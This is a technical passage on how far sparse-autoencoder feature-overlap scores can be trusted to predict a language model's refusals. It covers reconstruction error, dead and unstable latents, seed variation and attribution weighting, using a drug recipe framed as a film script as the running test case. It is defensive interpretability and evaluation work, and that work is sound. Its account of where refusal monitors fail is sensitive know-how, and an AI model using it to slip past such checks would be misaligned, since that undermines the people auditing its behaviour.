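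| Model | Variance along the line | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, rest | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAEs look best by total variance and the Gemma-2-9B SAEs look worst, but the Qwen SAEs leave out the most in the other directions and damage the model's predictions the most. Delisle and Tan trained fairly small SAEs on only 5 million tokens, so public SAEs may leave out less. However, the factor 1/(1 − w) follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any SAE that reconstructs the line well.

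Massive activations can also distort the overlap score. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations pointed at least slightly along the dominant line. GPT-2's dictionary had only about 65 such latents, so any two of these tokens would share nearly all their active latents, whatever the text was about. These tokens are only 1% to 3% of the total, but in Qwen-2.5-7B even ordinary tokens had about 27 active latents that pointed at least slightly along the line.

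In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first token of each text reduces the line's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains at 99.7%, so the analyst has to deal with the line itself. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations from which they had removed the line, then added it back to the output. This cut the Qwen SAEs' error in the other directions by about a third. For an existing SAE, they excluded latents whose squared cosine with the line was 0.01 or more, which removed between 0.7% and 4% of the latents in use. They used this filter to rank latents by importance, but it would also work for an overlap score.

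Whether a public SAE has this problem depends largely on preprocessing. The error outside the line was typically 2.1 times the reported total for *Gemma Scope 2* but nearly equal to it for the original *Gemma Scope*. For *Qwen-Scope*, the ratio was about 99 on unfiltered text and close to 1 without the extreme activations, which the Qwen Team also excluded from training. For one GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio was 10.9 on the raw activations and 1.03 after normalizing each token. To interpret a fidelity figure, a reader therefore needs to know which tokens it covers and whether it was computed on raw or normalized activations.

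Averaging over tokens can hide failures too. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report that a standard SAE for Qwen3-8B explained 77% of the variance overall. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. A plain average over all tokens could not be 77% with a quarter of them this bad, so the overall figure must come from weighting or selecting tokens in some other way.

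Even a correctly computed average doesn't describe the particular input an analyst wants to compare. Variance also doesn't measure importance to the model; in the three-entry example, whether the model refused depended on the missing 5%.

### Why a latent may never fire

Suppose the analyst expects a latent for drug synthesis to fire on the film script, but no such latent fires. Apart from absorption, there are four possible reasons.

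| Reason | What happens | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The latent is dead | It fires on no text at all | No finite sample can prove it, but a large and varied one makes it likely |
| The latent is rare | It fires, but on perhaps one token in a billion | More text of the same kind |
| The latent fires only outside the sample | It fires often on, say, Serbian chemistry texts, but the sample is in English | Text of a different kind |
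| The SAE never learned the feature | There is no latent for it | A linear probe that detects the feature in h |

Sample size limits how well we can tell dead latents from rare ones. A latent that never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens could still have a firing rate of up to about 3 in 10 million (for n independent tokens, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n). At that rate, it would fire about 300 times in a billion tokens of user requests. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles those requests. If a latent fires only on Serbian, sampling another 10 million tokens of English wouldn't help to find it.

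Definitions of a dead latent differ as well. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives a firing rate below 0.01% as a possible cut-off. A latent that fires on 0.005% of tokens would be dead by the survey's cut-off but not by Templeton and colleagues' definition, since it would fire about 500 times in their sample.

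In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that about 2% of latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents. Recent results suggest that it can, but the share still varies widely. Naihin and Stambler trained a standard SAE with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens, and none of the latents were dead. In their shorter runs, 77.4% were dead, and tripling the width raised the share to 89.4%. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% for standard ReLU SAEs with around 4,000 latents, and nearly zero with a modified training method.

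Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical architecture, width and sparsity on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%. They traced most of the difference to the average activation vector, μ. Before training, a latent with encoder direction w has the value

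    w · h = w · μ + w · (h − μ)

If μ is large compared with the variation between tokens, the first term dominates. Latents that point away from μ are negative on every input, and since a latent that never fires gets no training signal, most of them stay that way. First subtracting μ from the activations removed this cause of dead latents in every model tested. SAEs with no dead latents were possible for every language model in the study, so a large share of dead latents in a language model's dictionary is usually a sign of poor training rather than something unavoidable.

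Dead latents do not change the Jaccard index directly. A latent that never fires is in neither active set, so it adds nothing to the intersection or the union. In the earlier six-latent example, the score would still be 3/6 if the dictionary had another 10,000 dead latents.

But a dictionary with dead latents can make fewer distinctions. As Simon and colleagues point out, a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts. If latent 310, the screenplay latent, had been dead, the two inputs would have scored 3/5 instead of 3/6, and containment would have risen from 0.75 to 1. Unrelated inputs also score higher, because the same number of active latents comes from a smaller pool. In the earlier chance calculation, 41 of the 16,364 rare latents were active on a typical token. If 70% of the rare latents were dead and 41 were still active, their chance overlap would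 rise from about 0.001 to 0.004. When comparing dictionaries, the analyst should therefore count working latents rather than use the advertised width.

Features that the SAE never learned are harder to detect than dead latents, because nothing in the dictionary shows that they are missing. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's frequency in the training text matters most in determining whether it gets its own latent. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of getting one when it occurred slightly less than once per N words, where N is the number of working latents. For their largest dictionary, this is about once in 12 million words, and the name of an obscure precursor chemical could well be rarer. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working latents.

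A missing latent doesn't always mean missing information. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. Adding latents may not help rare features much if common features use up the new ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that vary along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a circle with 4, then 8, then 24 latents, each active on a shorter arc, so it may never use the added latents for rarer features.

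### Text unlike the training data

Whether a feature is rare depends on the text used to train the SAE. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens. On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than *Gemma Scope* SAEs of comparable width and sparsity. They also left less error that was linearly predictable, as expected if the *Gemma Scope* SAEs lacked latents for medical features. Part of the advantage may come from format, since most of the training text was exam questions that O'Neill and colleagues had put into a uniform layout.

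The labels show how the extra capacity was used. The medical SAE had latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear. On the same kind of text, examples from *Gemma Scope* included latents for the word "often", for "a" and "an", and for forms of "get". Two questions about different diseases could share general latents like these while part of the information about each disease was in the reconstruction error.

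In the refusal case, the SAE's training data may determine the result. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 case study by Kissane and others in which SAEs trained on pretraining text had no latents for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat data did. An analyst using an SAE trained on pretraining text could find high overlap between the film script and the tested requests even if the dictionary has no refusal latents. The chat-tuned SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* reduce this risk, but the analyst should still check a few plain refusals for refusal latents.

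A new input can also combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies this with training data in which concept 2 occurs with concept 1 and with concept 3, but 1 and 3 never occur together. It argues that SAEs fail on new combinations such as 1 with 3. In an artificial example, sparse coding, which solves for the activations separately on each input, recovered the underlying variables, but the SAE did not. A drug recipe written as a screenplay may also be a new combination, even if the SAE's training data contained plenty of screenplays and chemistry.

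An unfamiliar domain can therefore make overlap misleadingly high. If the dictionary has no latents for what is distinctive about the new input, the active latents will mostly concern syntax, format and broad topic, which are the ones most likely to have fired on some tested request. This could produce a containment of 51 in 60. Training an SAE on the new domain may help, but the analyst must then run the tested requests through that SAE too, and it may cover them less well.

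### Checks for each input

The simplest warning sign is a large reconstruction error on the input itself. The analyst can compute the FVU over just the tokens used for the overlap score:

    FVU(input) = Σ_t ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖² / Σ_t ‖h_t − h̄‖²

The result is informative only when compared with the same figure for the 400 tested requests. If those requests range from 0.15 to 0.25 and the film script has 0.45, the dictionary describes the script much less completely, and the script's list of latents is not comparable with theirs. Where massive activations are present, the analyst should remove the dominant direction from both sums. The tokens should also come from similar positions, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 positions of each text for this reason.

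Two inputs can have errors of the same size that point in different directions, as in the three-entry example, and the FVU would not distinguish them. The analyst should therefore also compute the cosine between the new input's error vector and that of its nearest tested input, which is −1 in the example. Even unrelated inputs may have error vectors with a fairly high cosine, because real errors share systematic components. For instance, Engels and colleagues report that *Gemma Scope* reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original vectors, which adds a piece of h to every error. Subtracting the average error first removes some of this shared part. The analyst should then compare the cosine with the same two baselines used for the overlap score. A low cosine matters little if both errors are tiny.

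Neither check shows whether the model uses what is missing. For that, the analyst replaces h with ĥ at the SAE's layer, lets the rest of the model run, and compares the output with the normal one. A common summary over many texts is the loss recovered, which O'Neill and colleagues define as

    1 − (CE_ĥ − CE_h) / (CE_0 − CE_h)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss with the reconstruction, the original activation or a vector of zeros in place. This tends to look good because zeros do so much damage. With Delisle and Tan's figures for Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rises from 2.51 to 2.63. If zeros raised it to 10, the SAE would have recovered 98.5% of the loss, despite leaving out a third of the variance beyond the dominant line.

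For a single input, it is better to compare the next-token distributions produced with the original activation and with the reconstruction, or to check whether the decision of interest changes. Both inputs need this check. In the three-entry example, the tested input passes because the model still refuses when the reconstruction lowers the refusal value from 1.6 to 0.6. The new input fails because the reconstruction raises the value from −0.4 to 0.6, which changes the model's decision from complying to refusing.

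A change in output is not always evidence of a missing feature, because ĥ may be an unusual vector for the model to process. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work in which SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. The gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors, so changes of that kind are a fairer control.

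This check requires running the model on the new request, and an analyst who does that could just read the reply. The check still saves effort when judging a reply takes a lot of work, because it needs only the next-token probabilities. It is also useful before any new request arrives. If the model normally refuses all 400 tested requests but refuses only 250 with the reconstruction in place, the SAE is missing something that refusal depends on, and its overlap scores should not count as evidence about refusal.

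The analyst should decide in advance which results void the comparison. The analyst can reasonably void it if the new input's FVU is above the 95th percentile for rewordings of the tested requests, or if replacing h with ĥ changes the decision on either input. When the errors are too large to ignore, a cosine below the 5th percentile for rewordings should also void it. High overlap does not compensate for any of these failures, because it covers only the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructed. Each percentile limit will reject about 5% of harmless rewordings, so together they could reject up to 10%. If that is too many, the analyst can use more extreme percentiles, but should not relax the rule about changed decisions.

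## Repeating the comparison with other training runs

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. If an analyst trains a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed, the film-script request will activate a different list of latents, and its overlap with the tested requests may change. If the overlap is above the threshold with one seed and below it with the other, the result depends on the SAE at least as much as on the model.

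The lists are bound to differ because the numbering of latents is arbitrary. Latent 12 in one SAE is unrelated to latent 12 in another. Researchers have therefore checked whether a latent in one SAE has a counterpart under any number in the other, and often it has none.

### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same counterpart in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at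 least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Training SAEs with more seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents unique to one SAE. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero, so further runs would probably keep producing latents not found in the others.

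Some of these unshared latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted where it fires with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10. Latents that appeared in more of the runs had better-scoring labels on average, so a good label is some evidence, but no guarantee, that another run would produce the same latent.

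Paulo and Belrose found that training runs had fewer latents in common when the SAEs were wider, or when TopK SAEs had more active latents per token. Runs had more in common after longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the differences between runs, because it gets worse with longer training and fewer active latents, both of which made the runs agree more.

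Every SAE in the original *Gemma Scope* collection started from the same seed, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team. An analyst who compares SAEs from that collection can vary the layer, width or sparsity but not the seed, so agreement between these SAEs may be higher than between SAEs from independent runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each individual latent reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active per token. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contain a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it:

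    reappearance rate of latent i = (SAEs with a match for latent i) / 95

The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10% reappeared in at most 5%, and they call these unstable.

An average of 0.75 means two of these SAEs typically share three quarters of their latents, far more than the 42% for Pythia-160M. One reason may be that Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match. They also let several latents share a counterpart, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched latents. The studies also used different models, layers and widths, so neither percentage applies to SAEs in general.

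The type of SAE matters as well, as these results of Gerasimov and colleagues for the same layer and width show.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |
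| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 3.8% | 60% |

ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations least accurately. JumpReLU SAEs, the type in *Gemma Scope*, had about a third as many unstable latents as TopK SAEs with similar reconstruction. Training the TopK SAEs for longer reduced the unstable share until it leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents were stable, although their automatic labels could still score well. The stable latents of the real GPT-2 therefore reflect something the model learned, rather than a tendency of SAEs to find the same directions in any network.

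### What unstable latents contribute

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The labels for unstable latents more often described the surface form of words, such as the substring "Tor" at the start of a word or surnames beginning with "Hart". Stable latents had labels such as the phrase "so as to" or words related to peace and calm. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Using only the labels, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy.

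To find out how much unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero. They measured how much explained variance the SAE's reconstruction lost and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the altered reconstruction replaced the original activation. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. At the average firing rates, removing the unstable latents eliminates about 1.6 times as many activations as removing the stable ones, yet it did far less damage by both measures.

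This is good evidence that unstable latents matter little for reconstruction and prediction on average, but a few of them could still matter for a particular decision, such as a refusal.

Unstable latents still have some structure, however. Their directions occupy fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and these dimensions are much the same from one seed to the next. For unstable latents, the effective number of dimensions was 59% to 65% of the size of the activation vector, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main dimensions of the unstable latents in one SAE also described the unstable latents in other SAEs well.

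The runs may therefore find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently, as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. Latents for the 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability. They acknowledge that it does not show that this causes every unstable latent in a real model.

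### Training data and training settings

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its latents are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens, and closer at 25 and 50 million. But for one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

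More data may not be enough to make two dictionaries match. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries converge as the data grows if, among other conditions, training reaches the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the numbering of its features. The solution may not be unique when features share a plane, because several sets of directions may describe the plane equally well.

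Other training settings can matter just as much. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large encoder and decoder weights when training TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of working latents that strictly matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the number that matched rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Much of the increase in the percentage therefore comes from having fewer unshared latents. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar latents.

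In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs at layer 3 of the same model without such a penalty. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of the latents had a decoder match in both of the other seeds. In Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalized SAEs, also at layer 3, fewer than 10% had a decoder match. So an analyst can't assume a typical degree of seed dependence, even for a familiar model and layer.

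Lim and colleagues also tried to identify stable latents from a single run, which would avoid the need to train several SAEs. They gave a simple classifier six statistics for each latent, including its firing rate, its average activation and its contribution to the reconstruction. The classifier ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Firing rate alone achieved 61%.

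The best single statistic, at 82%, was the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be more stable. A latent in a crowded region might just be more likely to have a similar direction in the other SAE, whether or not it is the right match. But the matched latents also fired on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

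A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 77% when Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, and 41%, worse than guessing, when they didn't. They also left out latents that matched in only some seeds, so the accuracy applies only to the clearest cases. With 256 active latents per token, the classifier was less accurate and only 3.4% of the latents were stable.

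### When two latents count as the same

Most of these studies match latents by direction, but Suvorikova and colleagues show that other kinds of similarity can lead to different matches. Take latent j from one SAE and latent k from another, with activations z_j and z_k. Decoder similarity is the cosine between their directions, d_j and d_k. Activation similarity measures how far they fire on the same tokens in the same proportions:

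    ρ = E[z_j z_k] / √(E[z_j²] E[z_k²])

Here E is the average over tokens. Activations are never negative, so ρ lies between 0 (the latents never fire together) and 1 (their activations are always proportional). Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. If these contributions are small, the first-order approximation from earlier applies, and each change is about −z J d, where J measures how sensitive the output is to the activation vector. If J is also the same for every input, then

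    causal similarity = ρ × cos(J d_j, J d_k)

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the size of the causal similarity cannot exceed ρ. If two latents have ρ = 0.6 and their directions have a cosine of 0.5 after multiplication by J, their causal similarity is 0.3. Under these assumptions, latents that never fire together can't have similar effects, however close their directions are.

Real language models do not have a constant J, and then the simple bound can fail. Suppose both latents fire together on 1% of tokens, each fires alone on another 9%, and every activation is 1. Then ρ is 0.1. But if the output is ten times as sensitive to both latents on the tokens they share, those tokens dominate the comparison. The correct bound weights each token by this sensitivity, and here it is

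    (0.01 × 10²) / (0.01 × 10² + 0.09 × 1²) = 0.92

Latents with similar decoder directions don't necessarily have similar effects either. Two directions can have a cosine of 0.98 and still change the output in opposite ways, if the output depends only on the small component in which they differ. The high activation correlations that Lim and colleagues found make it more plausible that stable latents matched by direction have the same role in the model, but they did not compare effects on the output.

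A one-to-one match also can't represent splitting. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Each latent gets a weight, a_j in the first SAE and b_k in the second, equal to its share of the total squared activation in its dictionary. A transport plan is a table whose entry P_jk is the amount of weight that moves from latent j to latent k. Its rows must add up to the a_j and its columns to the b_k. The best plan minimizes

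    Σ_jk P_jk × 2(1 − ρ_jk) + ε × (penalty for concentrated plans)

Each unit of weight moved between two latents adds 0 to the sum if they fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. The constant ε controls how widely the plan spreads weight over possible counterparts. Once the plan is fixed, the sum without the penalty measures how much the two dictionaries differ, and P_jk/a_j is the fraction of latent j's weight that the plan moves to latent k.

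In the earlier splitting example, latent 40 for illegal drugs became 40a for opioids and 40b for stimulants. If 70% of latent 40's squared activation occurs on opioid text, the plan assigns 70% of latent 40 to 40a and 30% to 40b. One-to-one matching would pair latent 40 with only one of them and leave the other unmatched.

The plan handles absorption similarly. Suppose methamphetamine text accounts for 40% of the squared activation of the first SAE's general drug latent, but the second SAE's general drug latent stays off on that text. The plan then moves 40% of the first SAE's drug latent to the second SAE's methamphetamine latent.

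Both results are exact only in simplified models that contain just the latents involved. The absorption result also requires the general and specific activations to be proportional wherever both occur, and ε to approach zero. In a full dictionary, all latents compete for the same weight, so a fraction of 40% does not directly measure absorption.

Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to SAEs that differed only in their seed, for two small models trained on simple stories (TinyStories-1M and TinyStories-33M), GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In TinyStories-1M, five SAEs disagreed about 2.6% more on texts about families (1.054) than on texts about animals (1.028). With 20 seeds, all 190 pairs of SAEs disagreed more on the family texts. In the five-SAE comparison, the choice of seeds contributed about twice as much uncertainty (a standard error of 0.0038) as the choice of documents (0.0018).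 For the other three models, the confidence intervals for the difference between topics included zero.

A disproportionate share of the disagreement between seeds came from latents that fire rarely or weakly. In the three larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues sorted the latents from highest to lowest by their squared activation on separate texts. The latents that supplied the last 10% of total squared activation accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement, while those that supplied the first 50% accounted for 16% to 29%. This suggests that weighting latents by rarity, which helps to reduce chance overlap, could also make a score more dependent on the seed.

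### Comparing scores instead of latents

An overlap test doesn't require the analyst to match latents across runs. The Jaccard index compares two active sets from the same dictionary, so the analyst can run both inputs through every SAE and compare the scores from each. This follows from the definition of the index, not from the studies above, which compared dictionaries rather than the overlap between two inputs.

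Suppose five SAEs with different seeds give the film script scores of 0.62, 0.58, 0.41, 0.66 and 0.55 against its nearest tested request. The mean is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.10. If the threshold is 0.50 for all five, four scores are above it and one is below. The 95% confidence interval for the mean, about 0.45 to 0.68, includes the threshold. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of seeds would give a score below 0.50. An analyst who had trained only the third SAE would have reached the opposite conclusion from the other four, with no sign that the seed was responsible.

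But the third SAE might give lower scores to every pair of inputs, so a single threshold may not suit it. Each SAE needs its own baselines. The table adds invented thresholds, each set at the 5th percentile of that SAE's scores for rewordings.

| SAE | Score | Own threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
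| 5 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The request now passes in all five SAEs. The margins vary less than the scores because the score and the threshold tend to rise and fall together. The confidence interval for the mean margin is about 0.01 to 0.11, and the request would score below the seed's own threshold for only about 6% of seeds. If the third SAE's threshold had also been 0.50, its low score would be a real disagreement, and the analyst should look for the latents that caused it.

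Five seeds is a small sample, and the thresholds also have sampling error, so a margin of 0.01 is not a clear pass. The analyst should decide beforehand how to combine the results, for example by requiring a positive margin in every SAE. Dropping the lowest score afterwards, or reporting only the SAE with the best reconstruction, would defeat the purpose of the test.

To compare rankings, the analyst can score 50 new requests in every SAE and compute the rank correlation between each pair of SAEs. If the rankings agree but the scores differ, the SAEs probably differ mainly in their general level of overlap, which a separate threshold for each SAE can correct. If the rankings disagree too, the seed affects which requests look similar, and no threshold can fix that. The analyst can also check whether the film script's nearest tested request is the same in every SAE.

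### Why the score may be steadier than the latents

A score can stay much the same even if many latents in the dictionary are unstable, because few of the unstable ones are active at once. In the main GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, judging by average firing rates, only about three of the 64 latents active on a token are unstable. Suppose two inputs share 40 of their other 61 active latents. If they share none of the unstable ones, the Jaccard index is 40/88 = 0.45, and if they share all three, it is 43/85 = 0.51. The unstable latents can change this score by only about 0.05. But about 20 of the other 61 are neither stable nor unstable by the definitions above, and these could change it by more.

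Unstable latents can also be interchangeable. For example, some features might lie in a plane that each SAE covers with four latents at right angles, with only the latent closest to the input firing. Suppose two inputs point in directions of 30° and 50°. They activate different latents in an SAE with latents at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, but both activate the 45° latent in an SAE with latents at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Whether this pair matches therefore depends on the seed. But if the latents are rotated at random, any two inputs 20° apart have a 78% chance of matching (70/90), so the average match rate over many pairs hardly depends on the seed.

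If an input involves ten such planes and the rotations are independent, the number of matches averages 7.8 with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Scores based on many latents will therefore vary less, in relative terms, than scores based on a few. If the analyst counts only latents about harm and there are four of them, changing the seed could shift the score from 0.75 to 0.25.

To test whether unstable latents affect the result, the analyst can match latents across several SAEs by decoder direction, remove those that rarely reappear, and recompute every score and baseline. If the margins hardly change and vary little between seeds, the unstable latents have little effect on this comparison. If the margins still vary widely without those latents, something else is the cause, perhaps stable latents that fire close to their thresholds.

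Even perfect agreement between seeds shows only that the score doesn't depend on the seed. Five SAEs trained on the same pretraining text could all lack refusal latents and give the film script the same misleadingly high score. The seed studies also mostly kept the order of the training data fixed, which Lim and colleagues note probably makes latents easier to match. SAEs trained on different text, or on the same text in a different order, may agree less.

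Training five large SAEs is expensive, and shortening the training to save money is risky. Results from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that briefly trained SAEs may reconstruct well while their latents still differ a great deal, so their scores could vary more than those of fully trained SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined SAEs from several training runs into one. They pooled the latents, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE of the original size from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. After about 2 million tokens of further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. An analyst could then compute a single score with this SAE, but someone would still have to train the original SAEs.

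An analyst with only one SAE can use a classifier like that of Lim and colleagues to flag latents that are probably unstable, then compute the score with and without them. A large change suggests that the result may depend on the seed. A small change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the classifier makes mistakes and a second SAE might still divide the remaining features differently.

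## Weighting latents by their effect on the output

An overlap score counts each latent equally, however much it affects the output. Two inputs can therefore share most of their latents and get opposite outputs, or share almost none and get the same output. This can happen with a linear readout, which multiplies each latent's activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose one such readout predicts a refusal when the total is above 0, and every active latent has an activation of 1.

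| | Mostly the same latents | Mostly different latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active on both inputs | 9 latents of weight 0.1 | 1 latent of weight 2 |
| Active only on the tested input | 1 latent of weight +2 | 9 latents of weight 0.01 |
| Active only on the new input | 1 latent of weight −2 | 9 latents of weight 0.01 |
| Jaccard index | 9/11 = 0.82 | 1/19 = 0.05 |
| Score of the tested input | 2.9 | 2.09 |
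| Score of the new input | −1.1 | 2.09 |

In the first case, the nine shared latents might respond to drugs, chemistry and the chat format, while the latent of weight −2 responds to fictional dialogue. The nine together contribute only 0.9, so the latent of weight −2 determines the prediction. An analyst who saw an overlap of 0.82 would expect the same prediction for both inputs, but the readout predicts a refusal for one and compliance for the other. In the second case, the shared latent might be a broad harm latent, and the other 18 might respond to particular wordings. The overlap could then be as low as for unrelated inputs, even though the two scores are identical.

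The two baselines measure how much the set of active latents usually changes, but not which changes affect the output, so a better threshold would not help.

### Estimating each latent's effect

A language model is not a linear readout, but for small changes around a given activation vector it behaves approximately like one. Let F be a single number that summarizes the output, such as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant reply. Let g be the gradient of F, which lists how fast F changes with each entry of the activation vector. The first-order attribution of latent i is its activation times the effect of its decoder direction on F:

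    a_i = z_i (d_i · g)

Removing the latent should change F by about −a_i, which is the earlier first-order approximation applied to a single output. One forward and one backward pass through the model give g, which is enough to compute the attributions of all latents. For a linear readout, a_i is exactly the activation times the weight.

The activation z_i is only one of the two factors, and *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) argues that it alone is a poor estimate of influence. The other factor, d_i · g, estimates the effect the latent would have if it fired. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, explain that the gradient helps to find latents that could cause a reply, while attribution helps to find those that did. A refusal latent that does not fire on the film script has an attribution of zero there, however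 large its gradient, so the analyst needs the attributions on both inputs.

Attributions can replace activations in the weighted Jaccard index. With a_i^T for the tested input and a_i^N for the new one, a signed version is

    signed overlap = Σ s_i min(|a_i^T|, |a_i^N|) / Σ max(|a_i^T|, |a_i^N|)

where s_i is 1 if the two attributions have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. The result lies between −1 and 1. In the first case above it is 0.9/4.9 = 0.18, and in the second it is 2/2.18 = 0.92, so the ranking of the two cases is the reverse of the Jaccard ranking. This is a simple extension of a standard index, not an established measure, and it needs its own baselines from rewordings and unrelated inputs.

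The sign matters because g differs from one input to the next. Suppose two inputs activate the same ten latents equally strongly. Nine of them have an attribution of 0.1 on both inputs, and the tenth has +2 on one and −2 on the other. The Jaccard index is 1, but the signed overlap is (0.9 − 2)/(0.9 + 2) = −0.38.

The analyst can treat the reconstruction error e as one more latent, with attribution e · g. In the earlier example with three-entry activation vectors, the two inputs had identical latents but opposite decisions. The latents had attributions of 0.4 and 0.2 on both inputs, while the error had an attribution of +1 on one and −1 on the other. Including the error lowers the signed overlap from 1 to (0.6 − 1)/(0.6 + 1) = −0.25.

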